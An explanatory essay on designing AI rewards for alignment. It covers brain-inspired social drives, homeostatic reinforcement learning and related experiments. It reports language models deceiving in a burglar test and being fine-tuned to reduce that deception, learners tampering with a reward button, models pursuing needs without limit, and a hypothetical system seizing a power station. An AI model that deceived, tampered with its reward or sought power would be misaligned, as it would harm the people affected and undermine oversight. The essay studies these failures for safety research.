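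But there may not always be a setting that makes the system both helpful and safe. If the system invents a drug that adds 1,000 units of pleasure, no setting will do both, because it will force bliss on people whenever s is above 0.05. The system might also avoid the loss of pride by gradually changing social norms until forced bliss seemed respectable. The optimist replies that a system proud of respecting people would foresee this and object. Byrnes thinks the problem is not hopeless in principle, but he doesn't know the right settings.

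### Pride in being right

Much therefore depends on what the system takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something. Someone may become a proud wine expert because the people they admire love wine. Or they may love wine first, then come to admire people who know about it and want to be like them.

Developers could try to make an AI copy admired people by using face recognition to choose whose approval counts as a reward. If they chose a decent man called Hugh, the system would probably learn to come across well to him, because he expresses approval every time it is rewarded, but only some of those occasions involve honesty. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how the system comes across.

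Byrnes prefers to start with a system that hates confusion and loves understanding things. Such a system might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in telling people the truth, even when it is unwelcome. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty himself. He would then ask the system how to protect the world from dangerous AI. This is his favourite plan, but he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and adds that the others seem worse.

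The plan also needs a way to connect reward to the system's ideas about people's feelings. Byrnes would have the system watch a lot of video, after which developers would find and label the concepts of human emotions it had formed. If they keep correcting the labels with new examples, a capable system will eventually reach situations in which the labels reward the wrong thing. If they stop, the labels may lose their meaning as the system's ideas change. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continuing the corrections. Much the same problem arises with human values, but few people can change their circumstances as fast as an AGI could.

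### Mammals, microwaves and a burglar

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested that human values are roughly the values people share with other mammals, combined with human intelligence and thousands of years of culture. An AI system learning values by watching people could start from what neuroscientists know about mammals' emotions. This would supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. For example, the assumption that mammals care for their young would at least be a reason to reject the mirror-image account of a mother's behaviour.

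Building mammalian social instincts into a reward function would be of limited help with value alignment. Mammals also fight over territory, and some kill each other's infants. Sarma and Hay attribute part of human values to culture, and that part includes most of the values people argue about.

In 2024 a group of researchers published a much broader roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. One of them summarised its case in an article for The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* People cope well with unfamiliar situations, whereas an image classifier can label a chihuahua as a microwave when a little carefully chosen noise, too faint to see, is added to the picture. People also usually understand what someone means by an ambiguous instruction. The roadmap proposes studying how brains do these things and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect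 artificial networks.

Most of this would make AI more reliable and better at understanding people, which is useful but not the same as making it care. According to the summary, the questions neuroscientists have barely answered include how people simulate other minds to cooperate and how they balance different rewards. The summary also warns that not everything about humans is safe and recommends copying only what is useful.

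Research on empathy has found that when people watch someone in pain, some of the same brain areas become active as when they are in pain themselves. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried a related idea on existing language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), they fine-tune a model so that its internal activity is more similar when it processes text about itself and matching text about someone else. In the main test, a burglar wants to know which of two rooms to go to, and the model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap object.

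| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little or none of their general ability. These results come from measurements on real models, which Byrnes's programme does not yet have. But the test does not show that the models had become more caring. Most people would not think better of someone for telling a burglar where to find valuables, and a model that had confused the burglar's aims with its own would also name the room with the expensive object.

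### Does anyone need this programme?

Some people doubt that the brain has a reward function. When a reader asked Byrnes why neuroscientists believe in one, he answered that the question is controversial and depends largely on definitions. The brain does RL if the term means any learning that follows something like Thorndike's law of effect, but not if it means the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish. The programme requires only that the brain does RL in the looser sense and has some innate signals that help determine what people come to want. It could still work if the retrospective theory of dopamine turned out to be right.

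The proposal to build human social instincts into a reward function might fail if kindness turned out to need no innate social reward. Being nice usually gets a child friends, help and sweets, so perhaps children learn it as a useful habit that spreads to other situations. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire disappears when it stops predicting reward, so a child would learn to be kind only when kindness brought a reward. That is plausible for a learner that keeps updating throughout its life, but habits can last a long time, and no experiment has measured how long kindness would last in a person without social drives.

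Others think language models make the programme unnecessary because they pick up a good deal of human decency by imitating text, without anyone designing a reward for it. The Asterisk essay concedes that if such models are enough to reach general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes thinks they will not be enough and that developers will return to agents that learn like brains. In December 2025 he argued that people can found and run companies but language models can't, and that a person learns to drive in about a week, while experts needed 15 years and $5 billion to teach a machine.

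The remark about companies is outdated. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Running a company takes much longer, but a difference in task length is a weaker reason to expect a new kind of AI than a complete inability to do such work would be.

The comparison with driving was about how much teaching each learner needs, so the arrival of driverless cars does not refute it. But Byrnes's readers pointed out that a new driver has already spent years learning to see and move, and has usually watched other people drive. People have also spent a century redesigning cars and roads to suit human drivers. Counting only the week of lessons greatly overstates how efficiently humans learn to drive.

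A better argument for the programme is that capable people are still trying to build such agents. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to make agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he succeeds, his agents will need a reward function, and they may not have imitation of human text to make them decent.

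Reward design matters for language models too. One reader of Byrnes's essay noted that developers already produce rewards by having another model interpret written principles, and that few people study how different rewards would change a model's motives. These points slightly weaken Byrnes's claim that reward design is neglected, but they strengthen his case for a field devoted to it. However, the circuit he proposes would be hard to transfer to a language model because it relies on a brain that has learned from its own pain and pleasure, and a language model has no body and has only text about pain to learn from.

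In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai doubts that perfect alignment is possible and argues that people should base their expectations of AGI on the general intelligence they already know, in animals and humans. No parent or school has ever produced a perfectly aligned person, and societies manage by keeping most behaviour within tolerable limits. This standard is sensible for a machine with about as much power as one person, but harder to accept for one that developers can copy. If a decent person does something seriously harmful once in 50 years, a million copies of an equally decent machine would do so 20,000 times a year.

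## Would needs that can be satisfied be a safer goal than unlimited reward?

Living bodies also depend on staying within tolerable limits. If a person's temperature drifts a few degrees from 37°C, they become ill, so the body sweats or shivers to bring it back. Biologists call this regulation *homeostasis*. Too much of something an animal needs can harm it, whereas an ordinary RL program always treats more reward as better.

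Klopf, whose ideas started Barto and Sutton's project, thought homeostasis was the wrong way to understand living systems. Barto explains in the Communications of the ACM interview that Klopf saw homeostasis as keeping things the same, whereas he thought intelligence was about maximising and improving. Barto adds that Marvin Minsky similarly remarked that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing. That inactivity could appeal to somebody worried about an AI system that never stops.

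Designers can score an RL agent by any rule, so they can give it a set level to aim for, but in most standard RL problems the score could always be higher.

### A meal worth minus eleven

An alternative comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define reward as the fall in an animal's distance from its *set point*, the level its body tries to maintain:

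reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 15. An animal at level 80 moves to 95, so its distance from the set point falls from 20 to 5 and the reward is +15. An animal at level 98 moves to 113, so its distance rises from 2 to 13 and the reward for the same meal is −11. In the earlier monkey example, juice always gave a reward of 1, but here the reward for food depends on the state of the body.

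When an animal has several needs, Keramati and Gutkin combine the shortfalls into one distance that grows faster than the shortfalls do. One version that fits their theory raises each shortfall to the fourth power, adds them up and takes the square root. If the animal at level 80 has no other needs, the meal reduces its distance from 400 to 25, for a reward of 375. If it is also 40 units short of water, the meal reduces the distance from about 1,649 to 1,600, for a reward of 49. A very thirsty animal therefore gets little reward from eating, which roughly matches how thirsty animals behave.

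Keramati and Gutkin prove that a learner that maximises this reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point over time. The proof requires the learner to discount later rewards. Suppose an animal 20 units below its set point can go directly to 5 below, or first fall to 60 below and then recover to 5 below. The direct route gives a reward of 15. The detour gives −40 and then 55, which also totals 15, so without discounting the animal has no reason to avoid a detour that could kill it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour gives −40 + 0.9 × 55 = 9.5, so the direct route is better.

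Keramati and Gutkin's reward closely resembles the bonus for progress that Ng, Harada and Russell designed. That bonus cannot change which policy is best, but Keramati and Gutkin's reward can, because it does not multiply the next distance by γ. This amounts to a penalty at every step of (1 − γ) times the learner's distance from the set point, which gives the learner a reason to stay near it. It also means the animal cannot gain by starving itself and then eating, the way Fido gained by stepping back and forth.

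A homeostatic learner can act before something goes wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a distinctive signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Such preparation is useful in an animal, but a machine that prepares for future shortages might do so in ways that people dislike.

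### The lever that tasted of salt

If reward depends on the body, a change in the body should be able to change what an animal wants. Robinson and Berridge (2013) demonstrated this in rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted the rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rats got a squirt of salt water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

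After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimicked a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

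A simple TD learner could not have done this. It would have stored a low value for the lever, and that value could rise only after it tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new need for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to a related effect, the way dopamine responses to salt depend on how much the animal needs it. But a reward formula alone cannot explain the rats' first approach to the lever, because they had not yet received any reward in their new state. They must also have known that the lever meant salt, and have inherited a tendency to want salt when they lacked it.

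An observer who saw these rats avoid the lever 50 times could have concluded that they would always avoid it. Similarly, a developer who tested a machine only while its needs were satisfied might learn little about what it would do when one was unmet.

### Enough food, enough water

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has made the most detailed safety case for homeostasis. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that a goal with an upper limit leaves a system less to gain from extreme actions, and so less reason to take them. Having several such goals should help further, because a surplus of one thing does not make up for a lack of another, as extra water does not make up for a lack of food.

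Suppose a system is 10 units short of both food and water, has 10 units of effort, and has a penalty equal to the sum of the squared shortfalls. If it puts all its effort into food, the penalty falls from 200 to 100. If it divides its effort equally, the penalty falls to 25 + 25 = 50. A system that maximizes the total amount of food and water gets 10 either way, and it would ignore water altogether if food were even slightly easier to get.

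Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that a homeostatic learner of this kind also avoids risk. Suppose it is 20 units of food short of its set point and can have either 10 units for certain or an even chance of 20 or nothing. If its reward is the reduction in squared distance from the set point, the certain option earns 400 − 100 = 300, while the gamble earns 400 or 0, which averages 200. A learner rewarded equally for every unit would value both options the same.

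*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a broader argument of the same kind. Stories in which an AI system gets rid of people usually assume that one overriding goal determines everything it does. Like Miller, the paper points out that evolved agents have many values. It argues that this variety keeps intelligence flexible in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligent system would have no reason to eliminate the variety. Humans are an awkward example for this argument, though. Napoleon's hunger could be satisfied like anyone else's, but he still invaded Russia. Perhaps this was because people also have a drive for status, which is much harder to satisfy. If so, a designer could leave that drive out, but having some needs that can be satisfied is clearly not enough to restrain a powerful agent.

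### Ten thousand units too many

Pihlakas built a set of small simulated worlds to test whether AI systems can pursue limited goals. The agents move around a five-by-five grid containing things such as food, water and gold. Pihlakas trained several standard RL programs for about a million steps in each world and compared them with random movement, a small language model and simple rules written by hand. The table gives average scores on layouts the programs had not trained on.

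| Task | Random movement | Best trained program | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share food with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The programs that were nearly perfect at eating without limit did about as badly as random movement when they had to stop at the right time. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. More training or different settings might have helped the learners, and GPT-4o mini attempted each task only once. Still, a limited goal is a poor safety measure if the system cannot learn to stay within the limit.

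In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models the problem as text. At each of 100 steps, a model read the current level of one or two needs and chose how much to add. Each level also changed at random. The model got 1 point for each unit it added. When a level was more than 10 units from the target of 100, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target. They ran each test ten times with each model, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

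Both models mostly succeeded with a single need. With two independent needs, they often managed both for a while, then began increasing one without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 units too high. At that point, it was losing 2,270 points a step on that need and gaining only 3 points for adding 3 more units. In another run, the amounts added grew from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and so on, and the level ended almost 11,000 units above the target.

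Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble those of a runaway maximiser, but they do not claim to know the cause. One possible cause they suggest is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions. The run that went 15, 20, 25, 30 fits this well, since 35 is the obvious next number. A model trying to maximise its points would have stopped, because stopping would have earned more points.

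The tested models were small, and developers have long since replaced them. Nobody had trained them on homeostatic rewards, and the researchers did not report how often each failure occurred. The tests are evidence that describing a limited goal to a language model may not be enough to keep it behaving moderately for long, but they do not show what training on such a goal would do.

### A button that satisfies every need

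In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested training on limited needs. A program had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earned up to 1 point depending on how quickly it finished. It also had three needs that grew over time, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and it earned reward by relieving them. In some runs, Metoyer added a button that instantly set all three needs to zero.

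The button could provide only a limited total reward. Each of the three needs started at 0.5, and the distance from satisfaction was the sum of their squares, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Each reward was the fall in that distance, so the rewards added up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A program could therefore get at most 0.75 from the button in one attempt, however often it pressed it. A program that pressed the button once and then finished the task scored well above 0.75 on every layout Metoyer checked, so the reward gave a perfect learner no reason to abandon the task.

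The actual learners almost always failed when they had the button. In the main task, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the button, but only 2 of 80 succeeded with it. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none succeeded with it. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 points for each press in the main task, the learners learned the task in every run.

The failing programs kept choosing their actions almost at random, so they look more like learners that never began to learn than like the addicts in the usual story about Olds's rats. This makes the result less sinister, but it still weakens the safety case, because the chance to tamper with their reward ruined what the programs learned even though the gain from tampering was limited.

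Some programs also went wrong without a button. When their needs grew quickly, they kept picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Their average score was about −0.94, much worse than if they had finished the task. According to the safety case, neglected needs should have led the programs to balance all three. The neglect did lower their score as intended, but they did not learn to do better.

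### Buying the power station

Even if these problems with learning were solved and a capable system pursued its set points exactly as its designers intended, it might still seek power, because needs it has already satisfied could go unmet later.

Suppose a system keeps a hospital at 20°C and loses 100 points if the heating fails. The chance of failure this year is 1%, so the expected loss is 1 point. A spare boiler would cut the chance to 0.1% and reduce the expected loss by 0.9 points. Taking control of the local power station as well would cut the chance to 0.01%, but reduce the expected loss by only another 0.09 points. If the system also loses 0.5 points for the effort of each step, it will install the boiler and leave the power station alone. A system that earned a point for every paperclip would have no such reason to stop, since a second factory could make as many paperclips as the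 first.

The limit helps, but least with more capable systems, which people worry about most. If such a system could take over the power station for 0.05 points of effort, it would do so. It would not count the loss to everyone else who needed electricity unless the designer had included it. Risk aversion would make things worse by giving the system more reason to secure its supplies. A system penalized for effort could also build a helper without that penalty and leave it to guard the heating day and night.

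A defender of homeostasis could answer that other needs would restrain the system. If it also had to keep its electricity use low, avoid disturbing the neighbourhood and stay on good terms with the staff, a takeover would conflict with those needs. The system would have to count its helper's actions as well as its own. This is reasonable if the list of needs is good enough, but then most of the safety comes from the list. A system rewarded without limit would also leave the power station alone if the penalty for taking it were large enough.

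*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the argument in a different way. People who expect AI systems to seek power often point out that power would help with almost any goal. The paper argues that this does not establish that systems with many different goals would actually pursue power. Winning a lottery would help with most people's goals, for instance, but many people never buy a ticket. The hospital example supports this distinction, because whether the system takes the power station depends on how much effort and risk that would involve. The distinction is only partly reassuring, though, since both should decrease as systems become more capable.

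Discounting future rewards is another way to restrain the system. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss a year from now counts for only 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, of its full size, so the system has little incentive to start preparing for it today. But this has the same drawback as rewarding fitness over only the next hour, since the system would have equally little incentive to prevent a boiler failure next winter.

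### Whose hunger?

All the needs discussed so far belonged to the system itself or were set by its designer. A machine that kept its own battery at 80% would have a limited goal, but it could still be indifferent to everyone around it. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tried to make simulated agents care about each other's needs.

In their simplest world, one agent has access to food and its partner does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The first agent can eat or pass food to its partner. When it was rewarded only for its own state, it hardly ever passed food, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. It began to help only when the researchers counted half of its partner's distance from satisfaction as part of its own.

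In this world, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's distance. Suppose the first agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. By passing food instead of eating it, the first agent takes a 10% risk of losing 2.94, an average loss of about 0.29. If it has no share in its partner's state, it gains nothing in return, however clearly it sees the partner's hunger. With a half share, it gains 1.47. If both are hungry, an agent with a half share gains 2.94 by eating and 1.47 by passing, so it feeds itself first.

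In a larger world, the agents had to infer their partner's energy from an outward expression. Pairs in which the first agent only read the expression survived for about 350 steps. When it also shared its partner's state, they survived for more than 2,000. This shows that knowing about a need is different from caring about it. But reading the expression was easier than it would be for a machine dealing with people, because both agents produced their expressions in exactly the same way. An agent could learn what its partner's expression meant by studying its own.

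The agents also had no way to stop sharing their partner's state, whereas Anna could look at her phone instead of at Ben, and Metoyer's programs could press a button. A machine that felt a person's hunger as its own might likewise find it easier to block the signal than to get food.

The researchers chose both the figure of one half and the partner. Hamidi and Deacon observe that homeostatic theories rely on evolution to explain where set points come from. A developer would have to supply a machine's set points and decide whose needs count and by how much. Some of those decisions are fairly easy, since most people agree about how warm a hospital should be. But there is no agreed set point for privacy or freedom, and even a person's bodily needs can be a bad guide to what they want. For example, a machine that shared the hunger of a prisoner on hunger strike would have a strong incentive to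 force-feed him.
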